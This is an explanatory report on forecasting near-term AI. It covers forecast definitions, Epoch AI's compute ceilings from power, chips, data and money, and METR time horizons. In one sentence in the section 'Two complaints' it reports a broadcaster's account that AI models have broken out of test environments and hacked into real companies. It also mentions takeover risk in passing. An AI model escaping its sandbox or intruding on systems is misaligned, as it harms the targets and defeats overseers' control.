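# Forecasting Near-Term AI from Engineering Limits and Measured Trends, and Weighing the Forecast Against Extreme Scenarios

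## What a near-term AI scenario is and how to state one that can be checked

Near-term AI forecasting means estimating what AI will be able to do, and what people will do with it, one to five years ahead. AI companies do it when they plan data centres, and governments do it when they plan laws. Some forecasters start from things that people can build or measure, such as chips, electric power, training data, money, test results and use at work. They collect the figures, estimate how much longer each can keep growing, and work out which futures are probable. Others start with an outcome that would matter enormously, such as a catastrophe, and ask how it could happen. The two approaches often produce very different forecasts for the same years, partly because people use words loosely.

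### Forecasts, projections, scenarios and extreme cases

A forecast is a claim about the future with a probability, a date and a test that settles it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median member of its expert panel expected the best AI system's score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a collection of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. These are forecasts if each figure is read as equally likely to be too high or too low, and they could turn out to be wrong. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, scored 33% on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed.

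A projection is a calculation of what follows if stated assumptions hold, with no claim that they will. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study that Google DeepMind commissioned, centers on a projection that, if recent growth persists, developers will train the largest models of 2030 with about 1,000 times the computation used for the largest models of 2025. Epoch AI adds that the growth will "likely" continue. This makes the projection almost a forecast, but "likely" alone is hard to mark right or wrong afterwards.

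A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, and it may or may not include a probability. A well-known example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US policy research organisation RAND, describes *AI 2027* as a specific path from current systems through rapid gains to AI that automates AI research. A reader can find every step believable and still give the whole scenario a low probability, because each added detail must also come true.

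An extreme case is a scenario with very large consequences that people judge improbable, or whose probability they disagree about. Such a scenario can still be likely or turn out to be true. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) examines one in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, and progress that would have taken years happens in months or less. The paper presents preliminary evidence that this could happen and states that much remains uncertain.

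A forecast should also distinguish between probable, plausible and possible outcomes. An outcome is probable if the evidence makes it more likely than not. Epoch AI considers it probable that training computation will keep growing up to 2030. An outcome is plausible if someone can describe a working route to it that fits what is known. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls each of three paths for AI progress up to 2030 plausible: it slows or levels off, continues at its current rate, or speeds up dramatically. These paths exclude one another, so at most one can be probable. An outcome is merely possible if nothing rules it out. For example, a new medicine that would not exist without AI could reach patients through the normal approval process by 2030, but Epoch AI considers this unlikely because the drugs that regulators will approve by then are already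 in development.

### Compute, benchmarks and time horizons

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its outputs. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, it grows by a factor of *g* to the power *t* over *t* years. A thousandfold increase therefore takes five years at fourfold growth and about four years and four months at fivefold growth. The projection for 2030 comes from this calculation.

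A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that people can compare different systems, or one year's systems with the next's. It becomes less useful once scores bunch near the top, because it no longer distinguishes good systems from better ones. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, Sarma and colleagues report that scores rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% by 2024, close to the roughly 90% of human experts. Scores can mislead even before they bunch near the top if test questions have leaked into the training data or developers have tuned a model to the test.

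A time horizon measures performance on a scale that AI systems do not max out so quickly. It is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, introduced the measure in 2025 and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025 gave a 50% horizon of nearly five hours. Two months later, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could "reliably" complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Most of this tenfold gap probably comes from what each counts as success, so the two findings do not conflict.

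### Why engineering limits help for about five years

A company that wants to train a very large model in 2028 must arrange the chips, building, power connection and money well in advance. Much of this has already been arranged. Epoch AI notes that the largest developers are already planning and building clusters of chips in line with the trend, and Sarma and colleagues cite spending of more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta. These commitments narrow the range of compute likely to be available in the near future. Owners of half-built data centres have strong reasons to finish them, so a certain amount of compute is likely, but much more would be hard to get because chips not yet ordered and factories not yet started will not be ready in time.

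Further out, the limits depend more on decisions that people have yet to make. Nobody has set the AI budgets for 2034, and there is time before then to build more power stations or decide not to. Small errors in a growth rate also compound. If a forecaster assumes that compute grows 4.5-fold a year but it actually grows threefold, the estimate will be 2.25 times too high after two years, nearly eight times too high after five, and almost sixty times too high after ten.

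The five-year boundary is approximate, and even within it the limits are a better guide to the inputs to AI than to what AI will be able to do. Epoch AI acknowledges that systems could improve faster than it predicts if compute is not the bottleneck. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the panel for the latest of Stanford's five-yearly reviews of the field concluded that few people five years ago predicted where AI would be today. Someone who had a good estimate in 2021 of the 2026 chip supply would still have had to guess what the chips would make possible.

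### Saying what the forecast is about

The first step, before looking at any data, is to state the question. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that people often confuse. *Capability existence* is when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. *Operational deployment* is when people have built the ability into widely used products or ways of working. *Societal transformation onset* is when the effects on productivity, jobs, security or relations between states become large enough to measure.

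The gaps between the stages can be long. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector lagged by two to four decades. Software can spread faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, so the old gaps may be a poor guide to AI. But distinguishing the stages still resolves some disagreements, because a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right.

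The Astral Codex Ten blog post *My AI Opinions* usefully separates when AI will be able to do most knowledge work from when it will actually do much of it. The post defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25% chance of it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. It then estimates the "diffusion gap", the time from AGI until AI actually does half of such jobs, giving a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten. A critic can therefore dispute either estimate without disputing the other. However, the post lacks an agreed way to establish that a system could do 90% of those jobs, and a dispute over that could continue past the forecast dates.

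How far can wording alone move an answer? Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. They asked some about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked others about "full automation of labour", which arrives when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. Both questions told respondents to think about feasibility and to leave adoption aside. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of the former by 2047 and of the latter by 2116. (People usually call these dates medians. Strictly, each is the year in which the average of the respondents' probability curves reaches 50%.)

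An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, at once or soon after. The 69-year gap is therefore strange, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains it. One possible explanation is that only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Another is that only the question about occupations came after a series of questions on particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Respondents may also have counted the time needed for adoption, though the instructions told them not to. Answers to the question about tasks also depended on how it was asked. Researchers asked for the year matching a given probability put the even-odds date 17 years away, while those asked for the probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

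Careful readers make mistakes too. Sarma and colleagues, whose study has a whole chapter on definitions, say the full-automation estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's wording expressly excludes deployment. Language models drafted most of that study's text, and the human researchers list conflated concepts among the errors they had to correct, but they seem to have missed this one. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that the earlier date, for tasks, has been far more widely reported than the later one.

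According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the organisers of a newer edition questioned researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, with 1,580 respondents in the analysis. The date for every task has moved earlier, to 2042, and so has the date for every occupation, to 2098, which leaves 56 years between them. Readers therefore learn very little from a headline that "experts expect human-level AI by" some year unless it includes the question the experts answered.

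A percentage can change meaning when a report words the question differently from the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panellists would say in 2030 that a "rapid progress" scenario best matched the state of AI, and the average answer was 23%. According to a comment under the institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute first presented this as the probability of the scenario and later restored the original wording. The two measures can differ greatly, because an expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, and the rest a slower one, may think there is almost no chance that a majority will choose it.

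### From a vague claim to a question with an answer

The claim that "AI will soon do the work of programmers" can be read in two ways. If it means that AI will write most of the code, it has already come true, at least in some places. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a report by Anthropic that, as of November 2026, Claude had written more than 90% of the code merged into the company's codebase. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. But the OpenAI figure still includes human workdays, so if the claim means that programmers will no longer be needed, it is still false. Someone who made the claim in 2024 could therefore disagree with a sceptic today about whether it had come true, and both would have a fair case.

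A claim that can be scored names a quantity, a threshold, a date and a source that will settle it. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked people about their own jobs. More than half of Anthropic's staff think AI will be capable of at least 80% of their current work by 2030, compared with 5% of US workers. This prediction has a quantity, a threshold and a date, but there is no obvious way to find out in 2030 who was right. The table below gives three complete versions of the claim about programmers; the employment threshold is only an illustration.

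| What "the work of programmers" means | Quantity and threshold | Date | Source that settles it | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | AI's share of merged code at Anthropic, above 90% | November 2026 (already met) | The company's own figures | Deployment, at one firm |
| Finishing a long job alone | Time horizon at 80% success, 167 hours or more | End of 2028 | METR, or a group using its method | Capability |
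| Holding the jobs | US employment of software developers, down by half from 2026 | End of 2030 | Official labour statistics | Societal transformation |

The middle row is the worked example from here on. **When will an AI system complete software tasks that take a skilled person one working month, about 167 hours, at 80% reliability, and will that happen before the end of 2028?** The 167 hours are a working year of 2,000 hours divided by twelve. They refer to the time the person needs, and the AI system may be much faster. The answer to the second part is yes if METR, or an independent group using the same method, finds such a horizon in any system that exists by 31 December 2028. The measurement may come up to six months later, since testers need time. A company's unsupported announcement does not count.

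The question is about software because that is where the measurements are best. A month is long enough to include planning, mistakes and recovery from them. Sarma and colleagues propose a similar milestone, the unaided completion of multiweek software projects, as a trigger for governments to revise any plan that assumes slow progress. The success rate is set at 80% because an employer can seldom use a system that fails half the time, although a one-in-five failure rate on month-long work would still require a good deal of checking. A yes would not show that the system can do other kinds of work, that firms have adopted it or that any programmer has lost a job.

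### Two complaints

One of two common complaints about how people discuss AI's future is that they neglect probable outcomes in favour of spectacular ones. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), from a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, reports sceptics who argue that talk of doomsday distracts from more immediate effects and could lead to rules that favour the largest companies. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that people exaggerate the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover, and he names "capture and centralized control of AI" as the biggest danger. If these critics are right, we need more forecasting of the kind described above, on questions such as who will own the data centres and which jobs will change by 2029. But probable and spectacular outcomes are harder to separate than the complaint suggests. TVW also reports that AI models have broken out of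 test environments and hacked into real companies, the kind of event that used to appear only in doomsday stories.

The opposite complaint is that trend-based forecasts leave out what matters most. Forecasters who use trends partly agree. Epoch AI states that extrapolating compute cannot show when general intelligence will arrive, and Sarma and colleagues write that trend extrapolation cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. They also warn against planning only for "comfortable, seemingly probable futures", since governments prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing that it is likely. On this view, a forecaster who reports only the central path has answered only the easy question. The objection applies even to the plain forecast about a month-long software task. Sarma and colleagues note that systems able to carry out even week-long projects might begin to automate AI research.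 If they did, the trend behind the forecast could break before the forecast's target date.

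## Projecting compute against limits of power, chips, data and money

How capable AI will be at the end of 2028 depends partly on how much computation developers can put into it by then. To project this, a forecaster extends the recent growth of training compute to the target year, then estimates the largest training run that the supply of each input (power, chips, data and money) would allow if the others were plentiful. The smallest of these estimates is the limit, because a run needs all its inputs at once. Growth can continue at its recent rate if the trend stays below that limit, but it has to slow by the date the trend would cross it.

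The limit that developers reach first is the binding constraint. Doubling any other input changes nothing until the binding one moves.

Epoch AI's 2024 paper *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* became the model for this kind of projection. Training compute was then growing about fourfold a year, and the largest runs had used around 5e25 FLOP (a 5 followed by 25 zeros). Six more years of growth at that rate would bring the largest runs to about 2e29 FLOP, or 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI examined whether electric power, chip manufacturing, training data and latency (the unavoidable delay in each step of the computation) would allow that growth.

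### Four ceilings for 2030

Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a training run of 2e29 FLOP by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, a model with public details. Meta trained it with about 4e25 FLOP on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100s, the standard AI chip of the time. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. The servers and network around it nearly double this, and cooling and power distribution add another fifth, which makes about 1,700 watts per chip and 27 megawatts for the cluster. The larger run needs 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch AI expected three changes by 2030 to reduce the power required by a factor of 24. Chips would do four times as much work per watt, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would double that, and runs would last three times as long. The run would therefore need roughly 200 times the power of Meta's cluster, or about 6 gigawatts (GW), which is about six times what a large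 aluminium smelter draws.

A developer might have to spread a 6 GW training run over several sites, because a single campus could probably offer only 1 to 5 GW by 2030. Epoch AI put the capacity of all US data centres at about 40 GW and assumed it would grow 15% a year, to 90 GW in 2030. Ordinary uses such as websites and cloud storage would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-equipped company might hold a third of that and give four-fifths of its share to one run. That would be about 8 GW, more than the 6 GW needed, but the estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 2 to 45 GW. Data links between the sites are a smaller problem, because adding fibre costs little compared with the chips.

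Chip supply depends on several stages of manufacturing. Silicon wafers were plentiful: two million H100s would use about 5% of a year's relevant wafer output at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips. The shortages came later in the process, in advanced packaging, which joins the processor to stacks of memory, and in the memory itself. This *high-bandwidth memory* supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. TSMC planned to expand packaging by 60% a year through 2026, and forecasts for high-bandwidth memory ran at 45% to 60%. Epoch AI therefore let chip production grow by 30% to 100% a year. A run of 2e29 FLOP needs about 16 million H100s for six months. Epoch AI's central estimate was that 100 million H100-equivalents could go to training by 2030, enough for 9e29 FLOP. (An H100-equivalent expresses a mixed stock of chips as the number of H100s with the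 same total speed.)

The data ceiling rests on a rule of thumb. Training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable internal numbers) for each token, a word or piece of a word. Under the "Chinchilla" scaling rule, the most efficient use of a compute budget is about 20 tokens per parameter. Writing *C* for compute, *N* for parameters and *D* for tokens:

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D* and *D* = 20 × *N*, so *C* = 0.3 × *D*²

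The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, enough for a training run of about 8e28 FLOP, which is short of 2e29. Images and video might add the equivalent of another 400 trillion tokens if each image or second of video counts as 22 tokens, but estimates of that number range from 2 to 290. Epoch AI's range for usable data therefore spans a factor of 50, and because compute rises with the square of the data, the ceiling on compute spans a factor of more than 3,000. The range excludes synthetic data, which is text that AI systems generate for training. A year later, Epoch AI thought developers might exhaust public human text before 2027, but it worried less about data because training models to reason needs little human text. By one estimate, training the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 started with tens of millions of human-written tokens and led to trillions of generated ones.

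Latency limits how fast a model can be trained, and adding chips does not remove that limit. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer needs the result of the one before, so more chips can share the work on a layer but cannot start the next one early. Training data pass through the stack in batches. For each batch, the chips compute forward through all the layers, then backward through them to work out how to adjust the parameters. The next batch can begin only after that adjustment.

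Each layer involves four matrix multiplications in a row, once forward and once backward, so eight in all. Epoch AI took 4.5 microseconds as the least time for one multiplication, however small each chip's part in it, and 9.2 microseconds for the chips to exchange results. Eight times 13.7 is about 110 microseconds per layer and batch. The shortest possible training time is then:

time = delay per layer × number of layers × (tokens of data ÷ tokens per batch)

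Larger batches mean fewer steps, but beyond a certain size they bring little further benefit. Assuming batches of 60 million tokens (the rumoured figure for GPT-4), a delay of 120 microseconds per layer and a limit of nine months, Epoch AI calculated that the largest possible model would have 700 trillion parameters. We can check this by working backwards. Such a model needs 14 quadrillion tokens, or 233 million batches. Nine months is about 24 million seconds, which leaves a tenth of a second per batch, enough for some 850 layers. Training the model would take 6e31 FLOP, 300 times the target. Messages travel more slowly between servers than within one. After allowing for this and for larger batches, Epoch AI gave a final range of 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP.

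| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power, several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | Runs of nine months at most | 3e30 to 1e32 |

These are 80% ranges, meant to contain the true value four times in five. Epoch AI concluded that training runs of up to 2e29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030, which means compute could just about keep growing fourfold a year through the decade. It identified power as the most likely limit, followed by chips.

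When the ceilings on compute are uncertain, the lowest of them will tend to fall below the lowest central estimate, because any one of several inputs may fall short. The gap is smaller if the inputs tend to fall short together. Epoch AI assumed, for example, that fast growth in chip production would tend to go with fast growth in power, since the same investment boom drives both. Treating such inputs as independent would make the forecast too pessimistic.

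### The power calculation

The power ceiling is the easiest to recompute, and anyone who reads about a planned data centre can use the same formula:

training compute = (site power ÷ power per accelerator) × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

An accelerator is an AI chip, and the figure for its power must include its share of the power used by servers and cooling. Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. The table shows the calculation for a 1 GW site and a 150-day run, using Epoch AI's figures for the H100 at 8-bit precision.

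| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators on the site | 1 billion W ÷ 1,700 W | about 588,000 |
| Peak speed | × 2e15 FLOP per second | 1.2e21 FLOP per second |
| Useful speed | × 40% | 4.7e20 FLOP per second |
| Compute over 150 days | × 12.96 million seconds | **6.1e27 FLOP** |

The H100 is no longer the newest chip, so a recent site is a useful comparison. Epoch AI lists the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle at 1.1 GW, with computing power equal to roughly 700,000 H100s, or 1,570 watts per H100-equivalent. At that ratio, a 1 GW site would deliver about 6.6e27 FLOP in 150 days. Sites full of the latest chips should do better. Leading chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so two years of progress would roughly double the result. A reasonable current estimate for 1 GW is therefore 6e27 to 1.2e28 FLOP in 150 days.

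The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5e26 FLOP. By these figures, a 1 GW site could repeat it in twelve days.

The formula also reproduces the 2030 conclusion. Eight gigawatts of chips four times as efficient as the H100 would deliver 6.1e27 × 8 × 4, or 2e29 FLOP, in 150 days. The power needed depends heavily on how long the run lasts. Epoch AI assumed runs of about seven months when it estimated 6 GW, but its 2025 report says that frontier runs seem to have settled at around two. Reaching 2e29 FLOP in two months would take about 20 GW.

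This partly explains why later estimates of demand came out higher. In *Scaling Intelligence*, Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute funded by electric utilities, projected that the largest runs would draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030. They expected power per run to grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, in part because they doubted that runs would keep getting longer. They did not examine in detail whether anyone could supply that much power. A supply estimate of about 8 GW for one run falls within their range, so there might not be enough power to meet the demand they projected.

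### A check that needs no watts

Epoch AI's 2025 report, *AI in 2030*, contains the figures for a simpler test. Frontier training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, while the installed capacity of leading AI chips grows only 2.3-fold. Both can continue for a while because one frontier run occupies only about 2.5% of installed capacity. But at 4.5-fold growth that share nearly doubles each year (4.5 ÷ 2.3 = 1.96). It has to grow 40-fold to reach 100%:

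years = ln 40 ÷ ln 1.96 ≈ 5.5

At these rates, a single training run would need every leading AI chip in the world around the beginning of 2031. Before then, either training runs have to grow more slowly or chip production has to speed up.

In practice the trend would have to slow earlier, since no developer will get all the chips. Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that the largest run could use about 26% of the stock, after accounting for the chips used by competitors and paying customers. The largest run's share would take three and a half years to grow from 2.5% to 26%, reaching that limit in early 2029, just after the deadline for the month-long software task.

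The date is much less certain than the arithmetic suggests, because it depends on the gap between two growth rates. Newer measurements of capacity growth are higher than 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* entry for 18 November 2026 reports that the world's stock of AI chips, measured by 8-bit computing speed, grew 2.6-fold in a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the rush for chips after ChatGPT.

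| Annual growth of capacity | Years until one run needs 26% of it | Years until one run needs all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold (Epoch AI, 2025) | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 2.6-fold (Epoch AI, 2026) | 4.3 | 6.7 |
| 3.3-fold (Stanford HAI) | 7.6 | 11.9 |

The test also assumes that runs stay the same length. A longer run uses more compute without occupying more chips. If runs lengthened by 15% a year, the 5.5 years would become about seven. The test is therefore good evidence that growth of four to five times a year cannot continue far into the 2030s, but weak evidence about exactly when it will stop.

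### Money as a fifth ceiling

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the hardware for a 2e29 run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but its calculation did not consider whether anyone would invest that much. The New Carlisle site cost $35 billion for 1.1 GW, which implies a similar price of about $250 billion for 8 GW.

In its 2025 report, Epoch AI concluded that companies would probably pay for this growth in compute. The cost of training frontier models had been growing two- to threefold a year, and the revenue of leading developers had been growing at about the same pace. If both trends continued, developers could justify each increase in spending with the income from the previous one. Epoch AI named a change in investors' mood as one of the most credible reasons for a slowdown, along with tight regulation, supply bottlenecks and a change in how developers build AI. Funding can tighten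 faster than physical supplies because lenders can change their minds in a week, whereas a shortage of electrical transformers takes years to develop and years to clear.

### The limits in late 2026

Spending has kept up with the trend so far. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, as Epoch AI had projected. The market research firm TrendForce, in *AI Server Shipments Forecast Raised to Nearly 31% YoY in 2026* (2026), expected the nine largest cloud companies to spend about 90% more in 2026 than in 2025.

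A June entry in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, the companies would have to borrow, sell shares or draw down their reserves, and further growth in spending would depend on lenders and investors.

TrendForce cut its outlook late in the year, according to a Taiwanese press report, 聯合新聞網's *研調：美國晶片管制、資料中心建置變數 AI 供應鏈成長動能承壓*. Lenders have tightened credit for AI chips and are looking harder at data centres without a large cloud company as a committed customer. Small firms that rent out computing power and have not yet secured funding are the most exposed. TrendForce also expects a relatively large spending cut at Oracle, which relies heavily on debt and new shares.

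| TrendForce's outlook | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in AI server shipments | nearly 30% (earlier forecast: 36%) | about 10% |
| Capital spending of nine cloud companies | $1.46 trillion, up about 55% | almost $1.67 trillion, up about 14% |

Servers also get faster each year, so added compute grows faster than the number of servers shipped. If new chips are 44% faster than the previous year's, as Epoch AI assumed in 2024, these shipments imply that newly added compute will grow about 1.9-fold in 2027 and 1.6-fold in 2028. By Epoch AI's count, it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. These projections are rough, since new servers may also hold more chips than old ones, but they suggest a marked slowdown in 2028.

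TrendForce considers 2027 safer than 2028 because companies have already signed contracts for most of the data centres planned for 2027. For 2028 it expects stricter rules on data centres in many US states, and suppliers have widely expected delays since the November midterm elections. The delays could begin in the second half of 2027 if customers turn cautious. *AI供應鏈2027仍有好光景 電力與監管壓力2028顯現* (2026), from the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES, gives the same timing, with suppliers confident about 2027 and pressure from power shortages and regulation appearing in 2028.

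New US export controls add a further limit, mainly on who gets the chips. 聯合新聞網's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追* reports that the rules extend licensing to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil and make data centres declare who rents their computing power. In response, DIGITIMES's analysts cut their forecast for Nvidia's 2027 shipments by 500,000 chips. They still expect total shipments of AI accelerators, including those Google and Amazon design for themselves, to rise from 15.8 million in 2026 to 26 million in 2027. The rules should slow Chinese companies more than the American ones that train most of the largest models.

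### Which limit binds now

At the end of 2026 the binding constraint for most of the industry is the supply of chips and their components, including memory. The evidence comes mainly from the two Taiwanese research firms, TrendForce and DIGITIMES. TrendForce reports shortages of AI chips, ordinary processors and the boards that carry them. DIGITIMES's analysts say that chip supply is so far below demand that Nvidia can sell to other customers any chips that export rules keep it from selling to China. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding from May that memory had grown to nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips. The high-bandwidth memory in these chips is a form of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. TrendForce expects DRAM supply to stay tight in 2027, with prices rising more slowly.

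A shortage of one input can reduce orders for others. According to 聯合新聞網's *集邦下修2027年記憶體產值預估 NAND價格轉跌、DRAM漲幅收斂*, Chinese cloud companies have cut their 2027 orders for storage drives because they cannot get enough AI chips to use with them. The drives are available, and prices for the memory inside them are about to fall. If power were the main limit worldwide, one would expect companies to stop ordering AI chips they had nowhere to plug in, and the chip shortage would ease.

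Power will probably be the next main limit on compute. It already limits particular regions and sites, and both Taiwanese firms expect limits on data centres to matter more from 2028. Epoch AI's 2024 study ranked power as the tightest limit and chips as the second tightest, but its projection was for 2030, so the different order today does not refute it. Money could become the main limit before power does. TrendForce's figures for 2028 combine slower spending with delayed construction, and the two are hard to separate because a company that expects to wait two years for a grid connection has good reason to postpone its borrowing.

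The 2024 projections have so far been consistent with measured growth in chips, but they seem to have been too low for power. Epoch AI assumed 30% to 100% more chips a year, each 44% faster, which implies that new capacity grows 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. Measured growth is 2.5-fold, in the upper half of that range. The 2024 central path for power had AI data centres in North America growing from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 8 GW by mid-2026. In July 2026 Epoch AI put AI's power draw at tens of gigawatts worldwide. If the United States has about half of that, as Epoch AI and EPRI assumed, it has already passed 8 GW.

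Capacity for "agentic inference", which means running a finished model through long tasks step by step, has grown much faster than other measures of computing capacity. According to the same November entry in Epoch AI's list, the world's chips could run 4.6 times as much of it as a year earlier. The Russian trade-press article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* explains that this exceeds the 2.6-fold growth in raw speed because long tasks depend heavily on memory and on communication between chips, where Nvidia's Blackwell generation improved most. Blackwell chips supply about 73% of the estimated inference capacity but only half of the raw speed.

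For projecting the size of training runs, 2.6 is the safer figure. The 4.6 figure is a calculated potential, and when Epoch AI ran a real model on one Blackwell system, the system reached about half the calculated rate. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow because the next generation of chips brings a smaller jump. The higher figure still matters for AI development because developers now produce much of their training data through inference, by having models attempt problems.

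### Compute for the month-long task

For the worked example, this step estimates the size of the largest training runs by the end of 2028. The starting point is Grok 4, at 5e26 FLOP in mid-2025, three and a half years earlier. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the largest run would use about 1e29 FLOP. If it grows only as fast as recent additions to capacity, 2.5-fold a year, the largest run would use about 1.2e28 FLOP, and somewhat less if TrendForce is right about 2028.

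Both figures are projections, and the more likely outcome lies between them. The leading developers have been taking a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's stock tripled. The computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, which is 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a training run at the end of 2028 would use about 3e28 FLOP.

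Reaching the low figure would take only one or two 1 GW sites, which already exist. Reaching the high figure would take about 16 GW at today's lower efficiency, or perhaps 6 GW with 2028 chips, which is hard to reconcile with two years of expected delays. A forecaster could reasonably use 3e28 as the central value and 1e29 as the optimistic end. Growth through 2027 looks fairly safe, and most of the uncertainty is in 2028.

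### Objections

Critics of this method can point out that limits rise when people spend money on raising them, and the power estimates support this. In 2024 Epoch AI's central projection had 30 GW available for AI in US data centres by 2030, and a year later Epoch AI and EPRI considered more than 50 GW plausible. Power is also cheap compared with chips. Epoch AI calculated that a developer who paid for its own gas-fired power stations would add only about 20% to its hardware costs, rising to about 40% by 2030 as the price of a given amount of computing falls. The chip limit could also rise, by about tenfold if TSMC gave all its most advanced production to AI.

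Spending takes time to raise these limits. Gas and solar plants take up to two years to build, not counting permits. New transformers can take two years to arrive, the average wait for a grid connection in the United States has reached five years, and transmission lines take about ten. Spending that starts today can raise the limits considerably by 2030, but much less by 2028. The objection is therefore strong against ceilings for the end of the decade, and Epoch AI concedes this by calling its power estimate conservative. Its power analysis also covers only the United States, although a developer could build elsewhere.

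Several of these studies also come from organisations with a stake in the findings. Google DeepMind commissioned the 2025 report, and a finding that growth can continue to 2030 suits a company that is asking investors to fund it. Utilities benefit from high forecasts of electricity demand, and TrendForce and DIGITIMES sell research to the industry they describe. Epoch AI states that the views in the report are its own, but its published assumptions are a better safeguard because readers can use them to redo the calculations. The 2025 report's own figures lead to the awkward result that its trend cannot continue unchanged. Its conclusions match those of the 2024 study, but this is weak support because the same organisation produced both. TrendForce's lowered outlook deserves some extra weight because its customers would presumably have preferred better news.

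Another objection is that better algorithms can replace compute, which would make a ceiling on compute a poor guide to what AI will be able to do. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has almost 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 but achieves comparable results on several benchmarks, largely because its developers selected the training data more carefully. Epoch AI replies that the most important algorithms have been those that let developers use more compute. The growth of training compute did not change when the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was introduced. Developers who find a more efficient method usually apply it to their largest cluster as well.

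That reply convincingly defends the compute projection, since no one has cancelled a data centre because a small model did well. The reply is less convincing as evidence that capability will rise with compute, so the forecaster also needs direct measurements of how fast AI's abilities have been growing.

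## Extrapolating measured capabilities

A compute projection estimates the size of the largest training runs in 2028, but not what the resulting models will be able to do. Forecasters usually predict capabilities by finding a scale on which past test results have risen in a straight line and extending that line to the target date. For the month-long software task, the obvious series to extend is METR's time horizon, because it is measured in hours of skilled human work.

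### How METR builds a time horizon

METR times people with the relevant skills on a set of software and reasoning tasks, then records how often AI systems succeed at the same tasks. The time people need is a good predictor of whether AI systems succeed. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that models at the time completed almost every task that takes a person less than four minutes, but fewer than one in ten of those that take more than about four hours.

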